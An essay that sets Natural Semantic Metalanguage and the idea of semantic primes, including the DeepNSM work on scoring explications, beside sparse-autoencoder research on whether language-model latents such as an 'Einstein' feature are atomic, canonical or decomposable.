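The idea goes back to Leibniz, who imagined an "alphabet of human thoughts", a catalogue of concepts that no definition could make clearer and that combine to form all the others. The Polish linguist Andrzej Bogusławski revived it in 1963. Wierzbicka (2021), in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*, recounts what followed. Her first list, from 1972, had 14 concepts. After she moved to Australia in 1973, colleagues tried the approach on languages as different as Chinese, Ewe and Yankunytjatjara. The list grew from the mid-1980s, reached 61 concepts in 2006 and stopped at 65 in 2014. They include I, SOMEONE, DO, HAPPEN, KNOW, WANT, SEE, GOOD, BIG, BEFORE, NOT, BECAUSE and LIKE.

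A *semantic prime*, NSM's name for a semantic primitive, must meet two conditions: no simpler words can define it, and every language can express it. Nobody can prove the first condition. Goddard admits, in a passage that Riemer (2006) quotes in *Reductive Paraphrase and Meaning*, that linguists can only show that all the apparent ways of defining a word have failed. For the second condition, Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* that there is evidence for the primes in over 90 of the world's six or seven thousand languages.

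In NSM, a language may express a prime with a word, a word ending or a fixed phrase, and one word may express two primes. Many English words for primes also have other senses. "Above" expresses a prime in "the sky is above the ground" but not in "I am above this work". NSM linguists therefore give each prime a few model sentences, such as "This person can't move" for MOVE, which is meant to exclude the sense in "Her words moved me".

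### Writing an explication

To write an explication, a linguist picks one sense of a word, collects sentences that use it, and drafts a paraphrase using primes as far as possible. The linguist then substitutes the paraphrase for the word in those sentences to check that the meaning stays the same, the usual inferences still follow, and no line of the paraphrase is superfluous. According to Baartmans and colleagues, an expert can spend weeks or months on a single word.

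Two explications are easy to compare because they share a vocabulary. Goddard and Wierzbicka's explications of "ill" and "sick" differ in one line, where "ill" has the extra words "not a short time". If this difference is right, "ill" should occur less often than "sick" near expressions for brief periods, which a researcher could check by counting.

Many words would need enormous explications if only primes were allowed, so NSM also allows *semantic molecules*, which are non-prime words with their own explications. Wierzbicka's sketch for "mushroom" describes a thing with two parts, one long and growing in the ground, the other above it and "like the head in people's bodies". "Head" is a molecule here. Its explication describes the head as above everything else in the body, movable when people want to move it, and round, and "round" is another molecule. Linguists are supposed to use molecules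 only when necessary, and each should be simpler than the word it helps to explain.

Molecules make the theory usable, but they also weaken one argument for it. Wierzbicka points out that the list has stayed at 65 primes while researchers applied it to more and more subjects. But if linguists can't explain a word using primes alone, they can use a molecule and leave the molecule's explication for later, instead of adding a prime.

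### "Smoke-smoke" and the concept of colour

Warlpiri, a language of Central Australia, traditionally had no word for "colour". Speakers could not ask what colour something was, only what it was like. They do have many words for how things look, some of which repeat the name of a substance. *Kunjuru-kunjuru* is literally "smoke-smoke", and a Warlpiri dictionary translates it as "dark blue, smoky grey, purple". Wierzbicka (2008), in *Why there are no ‘colour universals’ in language and thought*, thinks that this translation helps English readers find the right objects but misses the meaning. Her explication has three lines:

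| Line | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| "when people see this they can think about it like this" | Ties the word to seeing, and introduces a thought that people can have |
| "this is like *kunjuru*" | Compares the thing with smoke, the only molecule in the text |
| "when people see *kunjuru* somewhere they can see something like this" | Limits the comparison to how smoke looks, so that smelling of smoke does not count |

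None of the lines mentions colour. Wierzbicka gives a similar explication of *yukuri-yukuri*, "grass-grass", together with a Warlpiri version by the linguist Mary Laughren, so the analysis does not depend on English. Wierzbicka argues that "green" is a poor translation here too, because *yukuri-yukuri* refers to the brilliant green of the ground when fresh plants come up after rain.

Wierzbicka also explicates "colour", roughly as one kind of thing that people can know about some things when they see them well. To tell someone else about it, they have to compare it with what people see in certain places at certain times. Nearly all the words in this explication are primes, so in principle it could explain the English concept to a Warlpiri speaker who had never encountered it. She then treats "colour" as a molecule within the meanings of "red" and "blue".

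This partly answers Fodor's question about what is left of "red" once "coloured" is taken away. "Blood-blood" only makes a comparison with a sample, so it contains no "coloured" to take away. But the comparison helps only a person who has seen blood. The primes specify the kind of comparison, and the reader has to remember what blood looks like. No arrangement of SEE, LIKE and PLACE could replace that memory.

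The Warlpiri case also shows the risk of working out a word's meaning only from the things it applies to. At a conference in Canberra, the linguist David Nash recommended studying those things, according to PARADISEC's *How do we know what they see?* (2006). That is a sensible place to begin, but anyone who stopped there might well define *yukuri-yukuri* as "green". A researcher who labels a latent only from the passages that activate it runs the same risk. Wierzbicka checks her analyses against definitions that Warlpiri speakers gave in their own words, such as "like smoke" for *kunjuru-kunjuru*, but researchers have no such definitions for latents.

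### Does every language have the primes?

Critics have challenged several primes. Wierzbicka considers the dispute over HAVE PARTS the most serious still open. Nash and David Wilkins deny that Warlpiri has a word for HAVE PARTS. Speakers of Miskitu, a language Ken Hale studied in Nicaragua, describe the liver as "a thing of our body", but they can also call an intestinal worm "the thing of our stomach". The worm is in the stomach but not part of it, so "thing" does not seem to mean "part".

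Wierzbicka replies that "thing" does mean "part" in the right sentence. If someone says that people's bodies have many "things" and that the liver is one of them, nobody will think of worms. She cites as support the Warlpiri Bible, which translates Saint Paul's remark that a body has many parts as a sentence about a body having a head, arms, legs and many others.

These examples are good evidence that Warlpiri speakers can express the thought, but weaker evidence that a particular Warlpiri word has PART as one of its meanings, because listeners might infer the idea from the examples and the context. Hale accepted that all people share certain basic concepts and doubted only that every language has words for them. Nicholas Evans expects the sets of primitives in different languages to overlap without matching, and thinks some explanations may need gestures as well as words.

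Riemer finds a more general problem in how NSM handles words that seem to merge two primes. In Pitjantjatjara, another Australian language, *kulini* is used for both THINK and HEAR. NSM linguists say it has two separate meanings because each occurs in its own grammatical constructions. Riemer points out that they apply this test inconsistently. Wierzbicka gives "advise" a single meaning in "The doctor advised Bill to have complete rest" and "The doctor advised complete rest", although the constructions differ. Her explications also use the prime KNOW in five different constructions. If linguists can decide case by case when a difference in grammar counts, almost no evidence from any language could refute the list of primes.

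Describing the features of AI models in English would only require atoms that the reader understands and that are enough to build the descriptions. They would not have to be universal primes.

### Are simple words the best explanations?

Riemer doubts that explanations work by reducing words to simpler ones. He imagines a Georgian chemist who speaks almost no English and wants to tell him what the Georgian word for "water" means. She writes "H₂O", and he understands at once. The formula is more technical than the word it explains, but it works because he already knows it. Riemer concludes that a definition has to use what its reader knows, which varies from person to person.

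An NSM linguist could answer that "H₂O" identifies the right substance without giving the ordinary meaning of "water", and that the primes are a safe choice because everyone knows them. Both points seem fair, but Riemer's argument is stronger for labelling features. For a programmer, "Base64 that encodes ASCII text" is an excellent description, and better than a page of primes would be, even if the page were correct.

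His objection to the substitution test is harder to answer. To check that a paraphrase preserves a word's meaning, a linguist has to compare two meanings. NSM was supposed to provide the neutral language for such comparisons, but in practice the linguist relies on intuition. The Japanese noun *amae*, for example, means a kind of trusting dependence on another person's love. Wierzbicka based her eight-line explication of it on English descriptions such as "to behave like a spoilt child" and "lean on a person's goodwill". These descriptions are vague and culturally loaded, and writing the explication in universal words does not remove their bias. Riemer argues that the same descriptions would fit several different explications equally well.

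The metalanguage may also be less natural than its name suggests. Riemer cites Lisa Matthewson, who in 2003 questioned the claim that it uses only ordinary language, without technical devices. In the same debate, Goddard (2003), in *Natural Semantic Metalanguage*, compared NSM with "(other) formal systems", implying that it is one too. But Michaelis (2003), in *NSM and cognitive-functional models of grammar*, credited the theory with explaining why some birds seem more typical than others without giving up sharp boundaries between categories.

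Goddard has suggested that the project might work better in some respects than in others. Riemer thinks partial success is not enough for the theory, because an alphabet of meaning has to be able to spell every word. He is right about a theory of all meaning, but someone who only wants clear descriptions could still use the primes wherever they work.

### Small vocabularies from dictionaries and computer programs

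A computer can also look for a base vocabulary without relying on anyone's intuitions about simplicity. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They removed every word that defined no other word, and repeated this until no such words were left. An earlier paper, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), gives "apple", "banana" and "tomato" as examples of words that drop out. About 10% of the dictionary remains, which the researchers call the Kernel.

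The Kernel is still larger than necessary. Suppose a four-word dictionary defines "big" as "not small", "small" as "not big", "giant" as "very big" and "tiny" as "very small", and the reader already knows "not" and "very". "Giant" and "tiny" drop out, which leaves "big" and "small" as the Kernel. A reader who knows either of these can work out the other three words. The smallest set of words that can define all the others is called a MinSet, and it must include at least one word from every circle of definitions. In real dictionaries a MinSet contains about 1% of the words, so a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries needs several hundred.

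That is several times as many as Wierzbicka's 65, even though dictionary definitions are often only approximate. The method also doesn't show which words are the real atoms. In the toy dictionary, "big" and "small" are equally good choices, and every real dictionary has a huge number of different MinSets. A MinSet also doesn't explain how anyone learns the words in it, which the researchers call the symbol grounding problem. This problem is similar to Lewis's complaint about Markerese.

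Early language-processing programs used much smaller sets. In the 1970s Yorick Wilks built a translation system that represented each sense of a word as a formula over a few dozen primitives, such as MAN, STUFF and CAUSE. A liquid was FLOW STUFF. Such a formula only needs enough detail for the program to choose the right sense of a word, so it can leave out most of what distinguishes milk from petrol. Wierzbicka, by contrast, writes that she was searching for the truth about human concepts and was never interested in "constructing a system that would 'work'".

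Writing formulas by hand for a whole language is slow, and researchers increasingly had programs learn from text instead. In *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, Lauer (1995) used an encyclopedia to teach a program which concepts tend to go together, so that it could tell whether "styrofoam dinner plates" are dinner plates made of styrofoam or plates for a styrofoam dinner. Large language models learn much more from text, and some researchers now use them to write in primes.

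### A score for explications

Baartmans and colleagues wanted language models to do in seconds what takes an expert weeks, which meant that they needed an automatic way to tell good explications from bad ones. Their first measure, *legality*, checks how closely a text keeps to the primes:

legality = 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words

Any word that is neither a prime nor a common grammatical word such as "the" counts as a molecule. A 20-word explication with 12 primes, 2 molecules and 6 grammatical words scores 10 × (12 − 2) / 20 = 5. A text made entirely of primes would score 10.

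The second measure, *substitutability*, replaces the linguist's intuition with the predictions of a language model. The model reads a passage x in which a blank stands for the target word w, and the researchers record how probable it considers w. They do this again after giving it the explication e. The gain is

Δ_baseline = log p(w | x, e) − log p(w | x)

If the explication raises the probability of the word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the gain is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. Two further terms correspond to the other things a linguist checks. For Δ_min, the researchers remove the last two lines of the explication, one at a time, and average the changes in log-probability. A large drop suggests that the lines were doing some work. For Δ_ent, they remove two sentences from the passage instead. A small drop suggests that the explication already contained what those sentences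 implied. The score for one passage is

min(40, Δ_baseline − Δ_min + Δ_ent)

The cap of 40 limits the effect of outliers. The final score is an average over several passages and three models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

The last two terms simplify. Each is an average of two successive changes, so the intermediate steps cancel, and so does the probability given the full passage and the full explication. What remains is

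−Δ_min + Δ_ent = ½ [log p(w | x₋₂, e) − log p(w | x, e₋₂)]

where the subscript −2 marks a text with two lines or sentences missing. An explication therefore earns extra points if the model guesses better from the whole explication and a shortened passage than from the whole passage and a shortened explication.

This procedure partly answers Riemer's objection, because anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number. But it measures whether a reader can guess the word, which is easier than matching its meaning. For example, "the animal that barks" would score very well for "dog", even though it leaves out much of what the word means.

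To create training data, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write over 440,000 explications for words in WordNet, a large lexical database. They scored each explication out of 100 by adding the two measures and doubling the sum, and gave zero to any that contained the target word. Fewer than 15% scored at least 35. The researchers kept these, up to two per word sense, and used about 43,000 of them to train two small models, called DeepNSM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested these models and several others on 149 hand-picked words that were not in the training data.

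### What writing in primes costs

| Source of the text | Primes | Molecules | Legality | Substitutability | Contains the target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet definitions | 8.0% | 55.1% | −4.7 | 12.14 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 33.2% | −0.4 | 6.82 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 20.9% | 2.3 | 7.86 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 11.5% | 5.1 | 6.40 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.9% | 13.8% | 4.6 | 6.95 | 1.3% |
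| DeepNSM 1B | 61.9% | 10.6% | 5.1 | 7.02 | 5.4% |
| DeepNSM 8B | 63.9% | 10.4% | 5.4 | 7.34 | 3.3% |

DeepNSM 8B had the best overall score, 24.6, compared with 22.9 for GPT-4o and 13.4 for the dictionary definitions. In a blind ranking of the models' explications, reviewers put one of the two DeepNSM models first 46% of the time. But DeepNSM 8B's score was well below the 35 that the researchers required of their training examples.

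Ordinary dictionary definitions helped a reader guess the word much better, with a substitutability score of 12.14 against 7.34. Baartmans and colleagues call this misleading. They say the dictionary and the Llama models use few primes and often repeat the target word, which amounts to cheating.

Repetition cannot explain the whole gap. Only a tenth of the dictionary definitions contained the target word. Even if those had all scored the maximum of 40, they would account for only 4 of the 12.14 points, and the other definitions would still average about 9. Llama 3.2 1B repeated the word in nearly half of its texts and scored only 6.82, while Llama 3.1 8B repeated it in 2% and outscored both DeepNSM models. The researchers' other explanation, that dictionaries use few primes, describes the disadvantage of being limited to primes when a dictionary can use whatever word fits best.

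It is unclear how much informativeness explications lose by relying on primes. The scoring may favour dictionary definitions, many of which are one line long. If the researchers treated them in the same way as explications, removing a line would have deleted the whole definition, which would count as a large loss and raise the score. The models that did the guessing had also probably read many dictionaries and very few explications. All the models in the experiment are far behind those of late 2026, which might write better explications. Training also had mixed effects. The DeepNSM models are the two Llama models in the table after further training, which raised the share of primes for both. The substitutability score also rose for the smaller model, so a text with more primes is not always less informative, but it fell from 7.86 to 7.34 for the larger one, whose share of primes rose by 20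 percentage points.

Individual explications show the limits of the primes. The best explication of "elbow" relied on the molecules "arm", "middle" and "bend". DeepNSM 1B's simpler description put the elbow where the hand touches the body. For "hypothesis", GPT-4o and DeepNSM 8B left out the idea that whether people accept it should depend on what happens in a test. Gemini included this idea, so the primes can express it, but it is easy to leave out when writing with such general words.

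Explications kept more of their wording in machine translation than dictionary definitions did. The researchers used Google Translate to turn each text into another language and back into English, then compared the result with the original using BLEU, a score based on matching sequences of words. For Kinyarwanda, dictionary definitions scored 35.1 and DeepNSM 8B's explications scored 55.6. For Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, the gain was much smaller, from 19.6 to 23.3. Llama 3.1 8B's explications contained only 44% primes but scored 50.8 and 23.8 in the same two languages, so much of the benefit may come from plain wording in general. Round-trip translation can also hide an error if translating back into English reverses it.

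None of these explications consists entirely of primes. Even DeepNSM 8B's are about a tenth molecules, so the experiment does not measure how well primes work alone. It also covers only meanings that already have an English word, because the score depends on guessing that word. For a feature that no word names, researchers would instead have to test whether a reader of the explication could predict which passages activate the feature.

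## Splitting the 'Einstein' feature into simpler features

Researchers can also look for the parts of a feature without using words, by testing whether the direction of one latent is a sum of other directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to test the hope that a large enough SAE would find a model's "true features". They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

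### Adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The smallest had 768 latents, and the number doubled with each size up to 98,304. They then added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured how the smaller SAE's error in reconstructing the model's activations changed. They call this *stitching*. The error fell if the new latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the smaller SAE already had that information, the error rose because the reconstruction now included it twice.

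The outcome depended largely on whether the smaller SAE already had a similar direction. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. When the most similar direction in the smallest SAE scored below 0.7, adding the new latent usually helped. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", whose highest similarity to any latent in the SAE with 768 latents is about 0.3. Where that latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises twice as much as the larger one's. Adding all such latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

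So small dictionaries are incomplete. The larger ones may be too, since every doubling reduced the error and even the SAE with 98,304 latents did not bring it to zero.

Many other latents in a larger SAE are finer versions of latents in a smaller one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied three base64 latents that replaced a single one in a smaller SAE. Splitting alone is only weak evidence against atoms, since the smaller SAE might have merged several atoms into one latent. But Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger SAEs that each resembled *several* latents in a smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined things that the smaller one kept separate.

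### "Blue square" and "starts with S"

The sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss can explain such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, and its activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" vector and a "square" vector, which have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, rebuilds the activation with two latents at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only the "blue square" latent, at strength 1.41, because the sum of the two vectors has length √2.

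Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly, but the second has a smaller loss. It also suits SAEs that directly limit the number of active latents, because it uses one latent where the first uses two. If the dictionary is large enough, training can therefore produce nine compound latents and none that means "blue".

The same pressure has a stranger effect when one feature always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B with a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A second latent is active on "short", and its direction includes a small component of "starts with S". When they switched off the second latent, the model became much worse at giving the word's first letter. When they first removed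 only the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off no longer made a significant difference. The "short" latent was carrying the spelling information in place of the "starts with S" latent, which Chanin and colleagues call *absorption*.

They reproduced the effect in a toy model with four features whose directions were at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, one latent represented "the first feature without the second", and another pointed in the direction of the sum of both.

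Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It can make short labels inaccurate. The accurate description of the Gemma latent is not "starts with S" but "starts with S, except for 'short' and whatever other words have latents that do the same job". That description is finite and uses simple words, but its meaning is not simple.

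### The parts of "Einstein"

To test directly whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE processes only these directions, never text. It approximated each one using an average of four *meta-latents* from a dictionary of 2,304, and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

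An earlier blog post on the method, by Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, gives the parts of a latent that is active on mentions of Einstein:

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
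| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

An explanation of who Einstein was might well begin with "a famous German scientist". But the list also includes the spelling of his name, and other latents have parts that nobody would put in a definition. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into "mobile phones", "operating systems" and "Californian cities", presumably because Google is in California. The latent for rugby has a part for Ireland. These examples again raise Quine's problem of separating meaning from general knowledge.

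Bussmann and colleagues suggest that a model processing the name "Einstein" probably needs to have "German" ready too. Since the two go together so reliably, the sparsest solution is a single latent that supplies both, whether or not "German" is part of the concept. They mention two philosophical accounts of how concepts can have structure. A concept may contain other concepts, or it may only stand in a special relation to them, such as licensing an inference. A sum of vectors looks like containment, but it could also come from an inference that the model always makes.

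Leask and colleagues tested whether a latent's parts describe the whole by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the parts and asking it to choose the right latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so GPT-4o-mini only had to match "scientist, German, famous" to Einstein rather than to something like the word "let". Choosing between Einstein and Max Planck would have been much harder.

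Editing the model gives some evidence that the parts work separately. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced GPT-2's whole "Tokyo" latent with its "Paris" latent, France, French, Europe and the euro became the more likely completions of sentences about Tokyo. In a finer edit, they removed three of Tokyo's parts and added one of Paris's, which they had labelled as features of Romance languages. French and the euro were again the more likely completions, but the model still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

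Real parts should behave this way, but the researchers found the edits by trying every combination, and another edit is puzzling. It moved Tokyo to France by adding a part labelled "-us" endings, though "Paris" doesn't end in "-us". Either the label is wrong or the part does more than its label describes.

The meta-latents may also be less fundamental than they appear. They closely resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size, and a dictionary made of those latents reconstructs the directions almost as well. Any small dictionary is limited to broad categories such as "science". One reader of the blog post doubted that the result is strong evidence about atoms, since even an ideal set of features might have a lossy decomposition if discarding rare properties added little error.

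### What is left of Einstein

A meta-SAE that explains 55% of the variance leaves out 45%. An example with invented numbers shows why the missing part matters. Let all the named directions have length 1, and let the parts and the remainder be at right angles to one another:

Einstein = 0.5 scientist + 0.4 German + 0.4 famous + remainder

The squared lengths of the three parts add up to 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.57, so the parts account for 57% of the feature's squared length. The remainder has a squared length of 0.43, so its length is about 0.66, longer than any of the three parts.

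Suppose the model represents Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist, with the same three parts and a remainder at right angles to Einstein's. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.57, all of it from the parts they share. Without the remainders, their vectors would be identical, so everything that separates Einstein from other famous German scientists is in the 43% that the description leaves out.

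Fodor argued that taking "coloured" away from "red" leaves nothing that could be a meaning. With vectors, the subtraction always gives an answer, but it is not clear that the answer helps. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, discuss an identity that shows why. Suppose a model represents a red thing as "coloured" plus a leftover r. Then

coloured + r = 1.5 coloured + (r − 0.5 coloured)

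The right-hand side has a different leftover but adds up to the same activation. Since everything red is coloured, no example can settle how much of "coloured" belongs in the leftover. Both leftovers are active on exactly the texts about red things. Anyone who labelled either one from those texts would call it "red", so the vector version has Fodor's problem too.

Einstein's remainder might be easier to describe, since it could break down further into parts such as relativity, the violin and the hair, and a larger dictionary might have latents for those. Bussmann and colleagues write that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents" and leave open whether the remainder is unique to him. If it is, a complete dictionary needs one entry for Einstein's remainder and another for Planck's, much as Katz needed a new distinguisher for every colour.

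### Penalising latents that come apart

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent decomposable latents instead of taking them apart afterwards. The method trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together. For each latent with direction dᵢ, the meta-SAE produces a reconstruction d̂ᵢ, and the first SAE receives a penalty that depends on how good it is:

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and shrinks as the error grows. In the invented example, the meta-SAE rebuilds Einstein's direction with a squared error of 0.43, so with σ² = 1 the penalty is 0.65. If the direction had nothing in common with the meta-latents, the error would be 1 and the penalty 0.37. Training multiplies the average penalty by a constant and adds the result to the loss. This pushes each direction away from what the meta-SAE can currently rebuild. The meta-SAE then trains on the new directions,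 and the two training steps keep alternating.

Levinson compared the result with an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 Large, using 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. A measure of how strongly the latents' activity is correlated fell by 7.5%. A score for how well descriptions of the latents identify genuine examples rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions increased the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

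The first of these gains may be smaller than it looks. The ordinary SAE in the comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four others that Levinson trained to see how much the figure varies by chance averaged 0.00215. The improvement over those four is only about 2%.

The examples also illustrate ambiguity more than composition. In GPT-2 Large, one latent for "too" split into two, one for the sense in "too hot" and one for the sense in "me too". In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers. These distinctions are useful, and an English dictionary would make them too, but telling two senses of a word apart is different from analysing either sense into simpler meanings. Splitting also didn't always make the latents easier to describe. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, while the two that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174.

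If the method did work on a latent like "Einstein", it would presumably strip out "German" and "scientist" and leave a remainder. The remainder would be more atomic in the geometrical sense, but it would still activate on mentions of Einstein and still be labeled "Einstein".

Making the penalty stronger does not solve the problem, because at the highest setting the correlations between latents rose and the reconstruction error grew by 13% to 20%. Levinson's explanation is that some directions overlap because the things they represent have something in common, and forcing them apart misrepresents the data.

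*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after the Russian dolls, address splitting and absorption in another way, by dividing the latents into, for example, five groups. The first group has to rebuild the activations alone, the first two have to do it together, and so on. Latents in the first group contribute to all five reconstructions, so training favours general features there and leaves the details to later groups. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) reports that this reduces absorption and "blue square" latents. But in Grindrod's sample of labels from one such SAE, the group meant to be most general included error handling in just-in-time compilation, a technical programming topic, while the group meant to be most specific included the word "the".

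### Same data, different latents

A canonical set of features also has to be unique. An SAE starts training with random weights, and if it finds the model's true features, the starting weights should not matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to make the matches as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its cosine similarity with its match was at least 0.7.

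For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of the latents had such a partner, compared with only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. Even across nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared latents are harder to describe on average, but many have good descriptions. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to be about characters inside longer words.

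The figure depends on the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size. But their SAEs were mostly smaller and used an older design, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. Longer training also increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

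Peng and colleagues give the best defense of atoms so far. They prove that if every activation is exactly a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and those features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then the set is unique in a strong sense. No other set can describe every activation with fewer features at a time, and any smaller set must sometimes use at least twice as many. To illustrate why, they imagine someone whose window looks out on a tree by a sidewalk. This person can describe the view with one word, "sidewalktree", but to describe a tree somewhere else they also need a word for "no sidewalk" to cancel the sidewalk part.

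The theory also explains why smaller SAEs look messy. Suppose an SAE has to represent pets, all of which are dogs or cats. With one latent, it learns a blend that is active on every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so the general latent disappears. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Splitting and absorption should therefore be temporary, and the general latents should come back as the dictionary grows.

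Peng and colleagues used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents to test this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had counterparts in every larger SAE. The latent for words starting with "a" behaved as the theory predicts. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, it was active for only 24% of words starting with "ab". In the largest SAE, it was active for 95% of them, alongside a separate latent for "ab".

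These results weaken Leask and colleagues' argument that features become less atomic as dictionaries grow, but nobody has repeated them on the token-by-token activations used in most interpretability research. On those activations, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement. Peng and colleagues suspect that earlier SAEs allowed too few latents to be active at once, but Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more reduced agreement further.

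Even if Peng and colleagues are right, their atoms are not simple meanings. The features found in both embedding models include trade tariffs, trigonometric half-angle identities, and species of astragalus and milkvetch. An atom in this theory is a direction that an efficient dictionary would keep, and it may well be a concept that takes a paragraph to explain. A set of 131,072 such atoms, which may still be far from complete, is more like a large vocabulary than like Wierzbicka's list of 65.

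### Do the parts of an activation have to be parts of a meaning?

Grindrod, a philosopher of language, thinks that even if a few latents add up to the activation for a word, we can't conclude that what they stand for adds up to the word's meaning. In Grindrod's view, that inference confuses properties of the network with properties of meanings. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and you could rebuild many different words by recombining them. The columns are real parts of the printed words, but they depend on the font and the page layout and have nothing to do with what the words mean.

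The analogy shows that successful reconstruction proves very little about meaning. It does not show that latents are like the printed columns, and they clearly differ in one respect, because latents can be used to make a model treat Tokyo's inhabitants as French speakers while keeping the city in Japan. Grindrod accepts that the ease of interpreting latents is some evidence for semantic parts. But the evidence has to come from cases like this change of language, and the "-us" part that moved Tokyo to France is more like the printed columns.

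Grindrod also examined the latents for a real word, "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, four latents contribute noticeably:

| Label | Strength, as % of the latent's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" and "grown" | 45 |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15 |
| Word endings in "-ing" | 12 |
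| Verbs to do with the human body | 8 |

Together these are a sensible description of the word's role in the sentence. But the list is hopeless as a definition of "growing", because nearly all of the meaning is in the first latent, which is just "grow". Defining the verb "paint" with the noun "paint" had the same defect. Grindrod chose this word because it involved so few latents, and the model had only one layer, so the example is an illustration and not a survey. A random sample of latents from a larger model was no more promising. It included latents for references to salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries and pilots' licences.

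Latents have one advantage over the definitions that Fodor attacked: they come in degrees. A traditional definition either includes "male" or does not, whereas an activation for "king" could include "masculine", "royal" and "leader" in different amounts. In "a toy lion", the amount of "ferocious" could go down while "cuddly" goes up. Grindrod suggests that definitions may have failed partly because they were too crude to capture these differences in degree.

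That seems plausible for typicality, since an ostrich could have less of whatever makes a robin a good example of a bird. But Grindrod also asks what it would mean to halve the amount of "royal" in "king". It might mean that the model is unsure whether the person is royal, in which case the number measures confidence and is not part of the meaning. Degrees also make decomposition too easy. An activation in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, so almost any 768 directions can rebuild it exactly if the amounts can be chosen freely, including negative ones. Success is informative only if the rebuild must use few parts, and that requirement also produces "blue square".

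Grindrod prefers a form of holism in which the relevant relations are similarities of meaning. Language models place words with similar meanings near each other. On this view, two models represent the same meanings if the same words are neighbours in both, even if their spaces are arranged quite differently. This answers Fodor and Lepore's objection that holists have no good way to compare meanings between systems. Latents with similar labels also tend to be neighbours, so Grindrod treats them as further items in the same network, at the same level as words rather than beneath them.

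But both theories predict these neighbourhoods. In the invented example, Einstein and Planck have a similarity of 0.57 because they share three parts. Proximity is therefore no evidence for holism over decomposition. Grindrod's criticisms of decomposition are more convincing than this argument for holism.

Holism about latents also faces a difficulty, which Grindrod raises. A network needs separate items to connect, but between any two directions there is always a third. Grindrod replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. This is surely true of that pair, but the reply relies on human intuitions about meaning, and a model may have features about which people have no intuitions.

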